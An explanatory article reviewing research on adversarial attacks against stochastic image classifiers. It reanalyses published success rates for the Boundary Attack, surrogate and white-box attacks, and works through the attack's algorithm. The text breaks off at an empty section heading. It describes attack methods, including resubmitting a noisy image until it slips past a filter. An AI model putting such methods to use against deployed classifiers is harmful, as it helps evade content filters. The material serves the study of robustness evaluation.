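# Why stochastic neural networks appear more robust than deterministic ones to boundary and surrogate black-box attacks

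## What is a stochastic network, and what can a black-box attacker learn from it?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make such a network return the wrong class, often when a person would notice no difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a network that may correctly recognise a tiger cat but classify it as a bus after a slight change to the picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term as an altered input that stays similar to the original under some measure of distance and changes the model's prediction to one that suits the attacker.

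A conventional network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. A stochastic network draws random values each time it classifies, so it may label an image "cat" once and "dog" the next time. Tan, Elovici and Binder (2019), in *Exploring the Back Alleys*, attacked both kinds of network. A simple attack with full access to the network's internals broke both. Attacks that used only the network's answers did much worse against the stochastic networks. It is not obvious why, or whether the gap would remain if the attacker accounted for the randomness.

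### Distance and access

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation, the change made to the image, with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. A perturbation that is larger by one norm can be much smaller by the other. For example, a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.7. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both norms, so it is the smaller change by L2 and by far the larger one by L-infinity. Tan and colleagues capped the L-infinity norm for their simplest white-box attack (at 32/255 in its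 strongest setting), whereas the Boundary Attack, one of the two black-box attacks at issue, tries to make the L2 norm small. Their success rates for these two attacks are therefore not based on the same measure of distance.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to lower the network's score for the correct answer. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and typically relies on queries. In each query, the attacker sends one input to the target (the network under attack) and receives its answer. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

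How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the form of the answer. Under score-based access, the target returns a score for every class, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by testing small changes to the image. If a small change to one pixel lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69, the attacker learns that the change helps. Under hard-label access, the target returns only the top class. The same change then leaves the label as "cat" and the attacker learns almost nothing, unless the image is so close to the decision boundary (the surface in image space where the label changes) that the change moves it across. Hard-label attackers who search by querying must therefore make most of their queries near the boundary.

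Against a deterministic network, whose decision boundary stays fixed, an attacker who sees only labels can usually get about as close to the original image as one who sees the whole network, given enough queries. Brendel and colleagues compared their hard-label attack with three gradient-based ones by the median squared L2 distance per pixel value between the original and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 their attack reached 5.6 millionths, against 5.8 and 7.5 millionths for the two stronger gradient attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best gradient attack did clearly better, at 0.0022 against 0.0036.

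### Where the randomness comes in

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write a stochastic classifier as a function f(x, Θ). Here x is the image, Θ stands for all the random values that the network draws during one pass, and the output is a list of scores, one for each class. The ideal prediction averages each class's score over every possible draw of Θ and picks the class with the largest average:

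predicted class = argmax over c of E[f_c(x, Θ)]

Computing that average exactly is usually infeasible. The smallest binary stochastic network that Tan and colleagues tested has a hidden layer of 100 binary units, which gives about 10³⁰ possible patterns for a single image. Instead, the network makes S passes with fresh random draws, averages the S lists of scores and returns the class with the highest average score. This is the averaged prediction, for which Tan and colleagues mostly used S = 10. With S = 1, prediction is faster but varies more between queries. The averaged prediction is still random because each query uses new draws.

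The networks in the comparison get their randomness from Bernoulli draws, which have two possible outcomes, like the toss of a weighted coin. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), an early source for the idea, describes a neuron that makes a yes-or-no decision at random. The probability of "yes" varies smoothly with the neuron's input, and training can adjust it. In *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* (Raiko, Berglund and colleagues, 2014), hidden unit i takes the value 1 with probability σ(W_i·x + b_i), where W_i and b_i are learned weights and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

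Researchers developed stochastic networks for reasons other than security. Raiko and colleagues wanted networks that could represent several plausible outputs for one input, and hoped that the noise would also help them generalise. Another reason is hardware efficiency. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) replaces real-valued hidden units with Bernoulli draws because they use almost no energy on the proposed chips. How random a trained network is depends on its training as well as its design. Raiko and colleagues proved that if training uses only one random pass per example, randomness never helps a hidden unit, and the network tends towards ordinary step functions. If training accounts for the full average over the noise, a unit may do better by staying random.

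Binarized networks resemble stochastic networks but should be distinguished from them. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) restrict both weights and activations to +1 or −1, using one of two rules. The deterministic rule takes the sign of the underlying real number. The stochastic rule gives +1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as that number goes from −1 to +1. They mostly used the sign rule because random bits are awkward to generate in hardware. Tan and colleagues tested both versions, which is useful because both restrict values to +1 or −1, but the sign-rule version always gives the same output for the same input.

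There are many other ways to make a network stochastic. It can draw new weights from a learned distribution, as Bayesian networks do. It can use dropout at prediction time, randomly setting some activations to zero. Most networks use dropout only during training. It can also add noise to the input, or randomly crop and resize the image. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise to internal activations, with correlations based on how those activations differ between clean and altered images. A network with noise only during training is not stochastic in this sense. In *Faults That Fortify* (2026), for example, a graphics processor running below its normal voltage causes random errors during training, but the finished network is deterministic.

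The attacker doesn't need to know which of these is at work. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) treats any such system as a random function that returns each class with some probability, which depends on the image. Repeated queries at one image are independent draws from those probabilities. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the probabilities as precisely as desired, so the randomness increases the number of queries needed but doesn't permanently hide anything.

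### One neuron, worked through

In a simple example, the inputs lie on a straight line through the space of images, with position x running from −1 (plainly class B) to +1 (plainly class A). The network is a single neuron that fires with probability p = (x + 1)/2. This is the straight-line rule of Courbariaux and colleagues, except that the neuron outputs 1 or 0. If it fires, class A scores 1 and class B scores 0; otherwise the scores swap. Averaging ten passes then amounts to counting how often the neuron fired, and a coin toss settles a five-five tie.

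| Position x | Chance of A, one pass | Chance of B, one pass | Chance of A, average of 10 | Chance of B, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| −0.4 | 30% | 70% | 9.9% | 90.1% |

If we averaged the network's outputs over infinitely many passes, the result would be A for every x > 0 and B for every x < 0. The point x = 0 is the network's expected boundary. In general, the expected boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie in this infinite average. This surface is fixed, like the boundary of a conventional network, but a single query can't reveal it.

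The flip rate is the probability that a query returns a different class from the one the target would give without noise, which here is the class on that side of the expected boundary. For single passes it is 10% at x = 0.8, 40% at x = 0.2 and 30% at x = −0.4. Averaging ten passes cuts these to 0.1%, 26.7% and 9.9%, so averaging works very well far from the boundary and poorly close to it. At x = 0.02, one hundredth of the line's length from the boundary, a single pass returns the wrong class 49% of the time and an average of ten still does so 47.5% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 6,800 passes, and at x = 0 no amount of averaging helps.

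In this example, the result is the same whether the target averages ten passes before answering or the attacker sends ten queries to a single-pass target and takes the majority. In larger networks, the results can differ. Suppose class A leads by 10 points in one pass out of three, and class B leads by 1 in the other two. The average score favours A, but a majority vote favours B. Däubener and Fischer point out that both conventions exist in the literature on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and pools the results. A hard-label attacker can only count votes, and so may find a slightly different boundary from the one defined by average scores. The discrepancy should usually shrink when the target averages ten passes before each answer, because averages are distributed more symmetrically around their mean than single passes are.

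Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also consider a simpler kind of noise, in which a deterministic classifier's answer changes to some other class with the same fixed probability at every image. In the one-neuron network, the flip rate instead rises from zero at either end of the line to one half at the expected boundary, so the answers are least reliable where a hard-label attacker has to query the network.

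The example also shows two ways a stochastic network might resist attack. Its expected boundary might lie farther from the original images than a conventional network's does, in which case the classifier really is harder to fool. Or the boundary might be just as close, but the noise might keep the attacker from finding it. A low success rate is compatible with either. An adversarial image near the expected boundary fools a stochastic network on some submissions and not on others, so the success rate is itself a probability. Tan and colleagues submitted each image 100 times and took the share of submissions that the target misclassified.

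### The two black-box attacks

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random pixels, and moves it in small random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. It keeps a step only if the target's hard label for the new image is still wrong.

In a surrogate attack, the attacker collects the target's labels for a set of images, trains a second network (the surrogate) to imitate them, and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool another. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) credits Papernot and colleagues with the version that needs only labels from the target.

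Tan and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on four stochastic networks and three datasets. In eleven of the twelve pairings, it had a lower success rate than every one of their white-box attacks, even though each answer it received was an average over several passes. Brendel and colleagues had thought the Boundary Attack was the better choice against a random target. They wrote that adding dropout severely impedes attacks that estimate gradients from scores, and that attacks using only the final decision could be much more robust to "intrinsic stochasticity".

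## How large was the advantage, and how was it measured?

Tan and colleagues found the opposite of what Brendel and colleagues had expected. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's images fooled a conventional network every time but fooled the most resistant stochastic network in only about 26 of every 10,000 submissions. On CIFAR-10 the gap was narrower, with a success rate of 1.000 for the conventional network and 0.42 to 0.74 for the stochastic ones. These differences are large, but the networks differed in more than their randomness, and a success rate means something different when a network can give different answers for the same image.

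### The networks and the tests

The comparison covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PatchCamelyon (PCam), a set of small pathology images of tissue that a network sorts into two classes. The conventional network was ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Two of the three binary stochastic networks were fully connected, with one and three hidden layers, and the third was a version of LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. The two binarized networks had the same layout as ResNet18, but one used the sign rule and the other used random draws. Tan and colleagues also tested two spiking networks, whose units exchange pulses and encode information in the timing of those pulses.

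The share of unaltered test images that each network classified correctly varied widely, above all on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Random at prediction? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | PCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 0.988 | 0.842 | 0.789 |
| Deterministic binarized | No | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Stochastic binarized | Yes | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.780 |
| Binary stochastic, one hidden layer | Yes | 0.962 | 0.488 | 0.730 |
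| Binary stochastic, three hidden layers | Yes | 0.972 | 0.542 | 0.733 |
| Binary stochastic, LeNet | Yes | 0.990 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| MCSEFRON (spiking) | No | 0.861 | 0.372 | 0.671 |
| Convolutional spiking | No | 0.964 | 0.391 | – |

For each attack, Tan and colleagues picked images that the network classified correctly, using 500 for BIM, their simplest white-box attack, and 100 for most other tests. Each output of a stochastic network was its average prediction over ten passes. Each success rate below is an average over the images, each submitted 100 times.

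With 100 images, the standard error of that average is at most 0.05. Sampling error could therefore explain a gap between 0.42 and 0.47, but not one between 0.44 and 0.94. The tables give only one figure per pairing, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Boundary Attack results

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | PCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.730 |
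| Deterministic binarized | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.190 |
| Stochastic binarized | 0.044 | 0.445 | 0.008 |
| Binary stochastic, one hidden layer | 0.158 | 0.742 | 0.012 |
| Binary stochastic, three hidden layers | 0.044 | 0.466 | 0.005 |
| Binary stochastic, LeNet | 0.003 | 0.420 | 0.015 |

Both spiking networks, which are not random at prediction time, scored 1.000 wherever Tan and colleagues tested them. The attack code came from Foolbox, an open-source library, but they don't state their settings for the Boundary Attack. If they kept the defaults listed in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations and tried up to 25 random directions in each.

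### White-box results

BIM, the Basic Iterative Method, alters the image x in repeated steps:

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(∇J)

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss. Tan and colleagues took 100 steps with α = 0.05 and capped the total change to any value at 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255.

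They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises ‖δ‖₂ + c · f(x + δ). Here δ is the perturbation, f is a penalty that falls as the image moves towards misclassification, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. BIM uses the room that its cap allows, whereas Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest L2 change that works. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were:

| Network | BIM, 8/255 | BIM, 32/255 | Carlini–Wagner |
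|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deterministic binarized | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stochastic binarized | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.660 |
| Binary stochastic, one hidden layer | 0.952 | 0.987 | 0.582 |
| Binary stochastic, three hidden layers | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.797 |
| Binary stochastic, LeNet | 0.927 | 0.986 | 0.789 |

At its strongest setting, BIM succeeded on at least 98.6% of submissions against every network in the table. Nearly every picture tested therefore has an adversarial version within the 32/255 cap, even for the stochastic networks, so the Boundary Attack's lower rates can't be due to a lack of such images.

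The more refined attack did worse, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its smaller changes, since a stochastic network's classification can vary when an image only just crosses the expected boundary. They then added a penalty averaged over five randomly rotated and shifted copies of the image, which pushes the result farther across the boundary. This raised the success rate in nine of the twelve pairings of stochastic network and dataset. However, the Carlini–Wagner comparison wasn't quite even, because the attack searched for a good value of c against the deterministic networks but used a fixed value of 10 against the stochastic ones.

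On MNIST, the similarity under white-box attack depends on the strength of the attack. BIM's success rates there were:

| Network | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.190 | 0.796 | 1.000 |
| Deterministic binarized | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stochastic binarized | 0.247 | 0.429 | 0.595 |
| Binary stochastic, one hidden layer | 0.098 | 0.366 | 0.874 |
| Binary stochastic, three hidden layers | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.956 |
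| Binary stochastic, LeNet | 0.030 | 0.200 | 0.831 |

At 16/255, all four stochastic networks resisted BIM better than ResNet18 did, and at 32/255 the attack still failed on two in five submissions to the stochastic binarized network. So some of the MNIST advantage remains even when the attacker can see the whole network. The success rates fit two explanations. The expected boundaries may lie farther from the original digits, or BIM may be working from poor gradients, since a binary unit has no useful slope and both training and attack have to substitute an approximate one.

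### Transfer and surrogate attacks

In the transfer test, Tan and colleagues made adversarial images for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, kept those that fooled it, and submitted them unchanged to four other networks.

| Attack on ResNet18 | Stochastic binarized | Binary stochastic, LeNet | MCSEFRON | Convolutional spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 8/255 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| BIM, 16/255 | 0.428 | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.320 |
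| BIM, 32/255 | 0.413 | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.110 |

The stochastic networks show no clear advantage here. At 32/255 they were fooled slightly more often than the spiking networks, and the test included no conventional network as a target. Most of these images transfer poorly from ResNet18 to a very different network, whether or not that network is stochastic. Tan and colleagues suggest that the stochastic binarized network had one of the highest attack success rates with BIM because it shares ResNet18's layout.

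The lowest figures also lack a baseline. A stochastic network sometimes misclassifies an unaltered image that it usually gets right. If it does so on 5% of submissions, we can learn almost nothing about the attack from a transfer rate of 6%. Tan and colleagues could have measured this error rate by submitting each original image 100 times, but they report no such test.

For the surrogate attack, they trained a ResNet18 on the target's labels for 20% of the test images. BIM ran at 32/255.

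| Dataset and attack | MCSEFRON | Binary stochastic, LeNet | Stochastic binarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.253 | 0.390 | 0.422 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.710 | 0.434 | 0.266 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.670 | 0.203 | 0.130 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that stochastic networks are more robust than conventional ones to surrogate attacks, but again no conventional network was among the targets. The only target without randomness was MCSEFRON, a spiking network that has a single layer of learned connections and classifies 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It was less robust to BIM attacks than the stochastic networks on CIFAR-10 but more robust on MNIST.

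A fairer reading allows for how easily each target falls to BIM when the attacker can see it directly. On MNIST, white-box BIM fooled MCSEFRON on only 29% of submissions, so the surrogate version kept 86% of the white-box success rate. It kept 47% against the LeNet version and 71% against the stochastic binarized network. On CIFAR-10 the shares were 71%, 44% and 27%. By this measure, the stochastic targets do lose the attacker more on both datasets. With one unusual network as the only comparison, that is weak support for the claim. (Surrogates that were themselves stochastic usually did better.)

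### What else differed between the networks

The pair of binarized networks is the closest thing to a control in these experiments. On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack succeeded on 0.944 of submissions against the deterministic version and 0.445 against the stochastic one. Their accuracy also differed widely, at 0.876 and 0.647. The stochastic version still does better if we count the images each network got wrong from the start as losses, since about 5% of the test set would survive the attack on the deterministic version and 36% on the stochastic one. But the accuracy gap shows that random draws during training produced a network that had learned something different, so the comparison is between two different classifiers, one of which is also noisy.

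The two networks' accuracies are closer on MNIST, at 0.989 and 0.967, and the Boundary Attack's success rate falls from 0.980 on the deterministic network to 0.044 on the stochastic one. But this deterministic network is so fragile that almost any network would look robust in comparison. The weakest BIM setting fooled it 99% of the time, against 19% for ResNet18, and the average change that the Boundary Attack needed was so small that it rounds to zero in the published table.

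The distances raise another doubt. Tan and colleagues report the mean L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values. Multiplying back gives the average straight-line distance between the original image and the one that the Boundary Attack returned:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Deterministic binarized | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Stochastic binarized | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Binary stochastic, one hidden layer | 6.1 | 11.4 |
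| Binary stochastic, three hidden layers | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| Binary stochastic, LeNet | 4.0 | 5.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack stopped 14 to 27 times farther from the original image on the stochastic networks than on ResNet18. But it also stopped nine times farther away on the deterministic binarized network, which has no noise. That network's boundary was not especially distant, since the Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded with changes averaging about 0.12. Something about binary values seems to hinder the Boundary Attack even without randomness, at least on CIFAR-10. It is unclear how often this happens, because the reported distances are means, and a mean can be large when the attack gets stuck on a minority of images. Brendel and colleagues reported medians, which a few stuck images would barely change.

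A cleaner test would keep the trained network and remove only the randomness. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this for three randomized defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) by resetting the random seed before every prediction. The network then draws the same random values each time, so it keeps its weights and its averaging but always gives the same answer to the same image. Under white-box attack, the random and fixed versions of randomized smoothing were equally robust once the network pooled about five noisy copies of the image. But DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, kept 88% accuracy under attack, compared with 67% for its fixed version. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the 67% to 83%.

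Lucas and colleagues propose running black-box attacks on both a random network and a copy with its seed fixed, a comparison that is missing here. If an attack works much better on the fixed-seed copy, the randomness may be hiding a weakness. This test would suit the stochastic binarized network well because the copy would have the same weights and nearly the same accuracy, whereas the sign-rule network differs from the stochastic one in both.

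Tan and colleagues report one comparison within the same networks. When the stochastic networks answered from a single pass instead of an average of ten, attacks succeeded less often and less consistently. The weights and the expected boundary are the same in both cases, so the extra resistance has to come from the extra noise. However, the comparison pools all attacks and datasets, so it doesn't show how large the effect was for the Boundary Attack.

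### Why a success rate near one half is unremarkable

Because the Boundary Attack keeps only images that have fooled the target, a deterministic target will misclassify the final image every time it is submitted again. An attack that finds a starting point should therefore score close to 1, however far the final image is from the original. That distance does vary, and Brendel and colleagues used it as their measure.

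The same procedure gives a different score against a stochastic target, even when it works perfectly. The attack tries to reach the nearest point on the boundary. If it ends exactly on the expected boundary between the true class and one other, the target will return the wrong class on about half of all submissions (possibly more if a third class is also in contention). A deterministic network and a stochastic one with boundaries at equal distances would then score 1.0 and 0.5, even though they are equally hard to fool.

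This explains much of the CIFAR-10 gap. The success rates of 0.420, 0.445 and 0.466 are only slightly below what an ideal Boundary Attack would achieve, although the large distances show that the actual attack was far from ideal. Carlini–Wagner had similar success rates on PCam, between 0.476 and 0.493 on the three binary stochastic networks. Averages near one half don't prove that the individual images were on the boundary, but special robustness isn't needed to explain them.

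The MNIST rates of 0.003 to 0.158 need another explanation. An image that fools the target on 3 submissions in 1,000 lies well inside the region that the target classifies correctly, far from the expected boundary. The attack could still return such an image because Foolbox records the "best adversarial found so far", which here means the closest image that the target has misclassified even once. Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for a later version than the one Tan and colleagues used, warns that returned images may not fool a stochastic model on resubmission, and tells users to make sure that the model is deterministic. According to the same page, if the target misclassifies the original image before the attack begins, the software returns that image unaltered as a success at distance zero.

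The stochastic binarized network on MNIST fits this pattern. Its returned images were closer to the originals than ResNet18's, at an average distance of 0.5 against 1.1, yet only 4% of submissions succeeded. A chance error close to the original can't explain the results for the binary stochastic networks on MNIST, whose returned images were four to six times farther from the originals than ResNet18's and still rarely worked. The attack on these networks seems to have stalled early, far from the originals, at images that the target had misclassified once by chance.

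The PCam results don't fit this reasoning even for deterministic networks, where the success rate should be close to 1. The Boundary Attack scored 0.730 on ResNet18 and 0.190 on the deterministic binarized network, although BIM fooled both at least 97% of the time. The reason may be how the attack finds its starting point. By default, Foolbox blends the original image with random noise until the label changes. If a two-class network assigns all such noisy images to one class, the attack has no starting point for images already in that class. Tan and colleagues don't discuss this, so this explanation is a guess. But since the attack failed on about four in five images against the deterministic binarized network, its success rates of about 0.01 on the stochastic networks are poor evidence that randomness stopped it.

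### Border distance

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared attacks across noise levels. They found that adversarial accuracy, the usual measure for deterministic networks, was unsuitable for noisy classifiers. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when the attacker may change each by up to a fixed distance. Because noise lowers ordinary accuracy, the scores differ between noise levels even when the permitted distance is zero.

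Their deeper objection involves a second classifier, which takes a majority vote over infinitely many queries to the noisy one at each image. This second classifier is deterministic and has the same boundary as the noisy one, so a measure of how well an attack has located that boundary should give a set of images the same score on both. Neither adversarial accuracy nor the success rate that Tan and colleagues used does this.

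To compute the border distance, one draws a line from the original image through the image the attack returned, finds the point on that line where the true class and the adversarial class are equally likely, and measures the L2 distance from the original to that point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also divide by the square root of the number of pixel values, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare. Finding the point requires the network's true probabilities, which the attacker doesn't have. The researcher uses them only to score the attack after it has finished.

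In the one-neuron network from earlier, suppose the original image sits at x = 0.8, in class A. One attack returns x = 0.2 and another x = −0.4. If the target averages ten passes, the first image succeeds on 26.7% of submissions and the second on 90.1%. The border distance is 0.8 in both cases, because both attacks found the same direction and the expected boundary lies at x = 0. An attacker who knows the direction can always get a more reliable image by moving a little farther along it.

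A long border distance can mean either that the boundary is far away in every direction or that the attack picked a bad direction. To separate the two, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took a single MNIST network and replaced its label with a random different one on 5% of queries, which leaves the expected boundary unchanged. The Boundary Attack's median border distance still rose 34-fold, from 0.46 to 15.58 in hundredths of their rescaled unit, so the whole increase comes from the attack's failure to find the boundary. With 10% of labels replaced, the distance was 15.84. Tan and colleagues report only the distance to the returned image, which could lie on either side of the boundary, so the two explanations can't be separated in their figures.

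### Repeated submission

A success rate also describes a single attempt, and many attackers can try again. If one adversarial image fools the target with probability p, and each submission uses fresh random draws, the chance of at least one success in k submissions is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an image has probability p of succeeding on each submission, five submissions give a 95% chance of at least one success when p = 0.445. When p = 0.044, it takes 50 submissions to reach 90%. Resubmitting an image to a deterministic target doesn't help, because an image that fails once will always fail.

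Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and no adversarial changes. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's chance of answering correctly every time fell below the accuracy of the fixed-seed version. This happened even with the 100 noisy copies per prediction that the defence's designers had used. The attacker needs only the hard label and no optimisation. The threat is realistic where queries are easy to make, failures carry no penalty and one success is enough, as with getting a banned picture past a filter. It matters less where the first failed attempt raises an alarm.

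The published averages can't be used directly in the formula because p differs between images. The stochastic binarized network's average on CIFAR-10 was 0.445. If every image had p = 0.445, submitting each one five times would fool the target on 95% of them. If 44.5% of the images worked every time and the rest never did, five submissions would fool it on only 44.5%. Any other mixture with the same average falls between those limits. On MNIST, where the same network's average was 0.044, the limits after 50 submissions are 4% and 90%. Tan and colleagues submitted every image 100 times, so they could estimate p for each one, but they published only the averages.

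## Why does a little label noise break the Boundary Attack?

The Boundary Attack takes thousands of small steps and decides whether to keep each one based on a single label from the target. A deterministic network always returns the same label for the same input, so the steps add up to steady progress. With a noisy target, a candidate image can pass as adversarial when it usually would not. The attack then moves to that image and never checks it again, so these errors accumulate.

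### How the walk works

The attack of Brendel and colleagues runs as follows:

1. It draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255 and repeats this until the target misclassifies the result, which becomes the starting image.
2. It takes a random step sideways. The length of the step is a small share δ of the current distance to the original image, and the attack corrects the result so that this distance doesn't change.
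3. It moves the candidate towards the original, shortening the distance by a small share ε.
4. It queries the candidate. If the target's label is still wrong, the candidate replaces the current image. Otherwise the attack discards it and tries a new random step from the same place.
5. As it goes along, it adjusts δ and ε.

The attack adjusts δ and ε according to how often its steps succeed. If the current image lies on the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of all random sideways steps should stay adversarial. The attack therefore also queries the sideways step on its own, and it reduces δ if far fewer than half of these steps stay adversarial and increases δ if about half or more do. It reduces ε when too few of the steps towards the original succeed. Brendel and colleagues regard the attack as converged once ε has shrunk to zero. By default,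 Foolbox starts both shares at 0.01 and changes them by a factor of 1.5.

Against a deterministic target, the current image never gets farther from the original, but the attack needs many queries. On ResNet-50, a network for large photographs, the attack needed an average of 1.2 million predictions to converge.

Brendel and colleagues expected hard-label attacks to cope well with randomness, but the defence they tested was defensive distillation, a training method that leaves the network with almost no usable gradient. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's labels, so distillation made little difference on MNIST, where the median squared distance per pixel value rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. A distilled network still returns the same label every time for the same input, whereas randomness makes the labels unreliable.

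### Why the errors don't cancel

A wrong label from the target can affect the attack in two ways. If the target returns the correct class for a candidate that is really adversarial, the attack discards a good candidate and draws another, which takes a query or two. If the target returns a wrong class for a candidate that really belongs to the correct class, the attack moves there and can't detect the mistake, because it never queries an accepted image again. In THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary*, a public implementation of the attack, one "adversarial" answer is enough for the candidate to overwrite the current image.

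Brendel and colleagues don't discuss what happens next, but we can infer it from the algorithm. The current image now lies inside the correct class, and so do nearly all the candidates around it. The attack rejects these candidates when the target labels them correctly. It can move only when the target makes another error, and each such move takes the image closer to the original and usually deeper into the correct class. If the attack tests the sideways step separately, a move requires two errors in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 400 at a flip rate of 5%.

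A random sideways step is unlikely to bring the image back across the boundary. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and a random step in 784 dimensions typically covers only about 1/28 of its length in any particular direction (28 is the square root of 784). With both shares at 0.01, one full step straight into the correct class therefore moves the image about 28 times as far as a typical sideways step could move it back.

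Meanwhile, the share of successful steps has fallen far below one half, so the attack keeps reducing δ and ε. Ten reductions by a factor of 1.5 shrink a step to less than 2% of its former length. As ε approaches zero, the attack meets its convergence test even though it is stuck.

The one-neuron network from earlier shows how far this can go even when the target averages ten passes per answer. The original image is at x = 0.8, in class A, and the expected boundary is at x = 0. On a line there is no sideways direction, so suppose that the attack only tries steps of 0.2 towards the original. Without noise it could never get past x = 0. With noise, the numbers are:

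| Step | Chance that the target returns B at the new position | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 26.7% | 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 9.9% | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.0% | 51 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1% | 1,100 |

After about 65 queries, the attack has an image at x = 0.6 that fools the target on only 2% of submissions. It got there by repeating each step until the target made a mistake. A real Boundary Attack would shrink its steps as the rejections mounted, so it probably wouldn't get as deep. But it would also keep steps that succeeded only by chance, which would explain how it can return images that rarely fool the target.

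The border distance depends only on direction, so crossing the boundary doesn't by itself increase it. In a real image space, crossing hurts the attack because it stops searching for better directions. If it crosses early, while its direction is still close to that of the random starting image, it keeps a poor direction for the rest of the run.

### Tan and colleagues' explanation

Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to an unstable decision boundary. The network's predictions for the same image vary, so the attack gets inaccurate feedback on whether a candidate has crossed the boundary.

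They support this with two pairs of plots that compare ResNet18 with the LeNet version of the binary stochastic network. The first pair shows the networks' scores for training images, arranged by t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and keeps similar items close together. The classes overlap more on the stochastic network's map, and Tan and colleagues see no clear boundary between them. They describe the images as MNIST in the text but as CIFAR-10 in the caption. If the images are from MNIST, a difference in accuracy would not explain the extra overlap, because the two networks are almost equally accurate on that dataset. But the stochastic network is much less accurate on CIFAR-10, so we would expect more overlap there even if the network were not random.

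The other pair shows a flat slice through image space that passes through three images. Colours mark the predicted class at each point and fade where the stochastic network's predictions vary. ResNet18's regions have fixed edges. The stochastic network's edges are, in Tan and colleagues' words, "much more spiky and noisy", with pale zones of high variance around them. This is one slice of one network, and some of the spikiness may come from how such pictures are made. If a point near the expected boundary gets its colour from a limited number of passes, the colour is partly random, so redrawing the picture would move the spikes, and the expected boundary could still be smooth.

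Inaccurate feedback is certainly part of the explanation. The errors also fail to average out over thousands of steps, because the one-sided acceptance rule discards some of them and builds on others.

### A test with a fixed boundary

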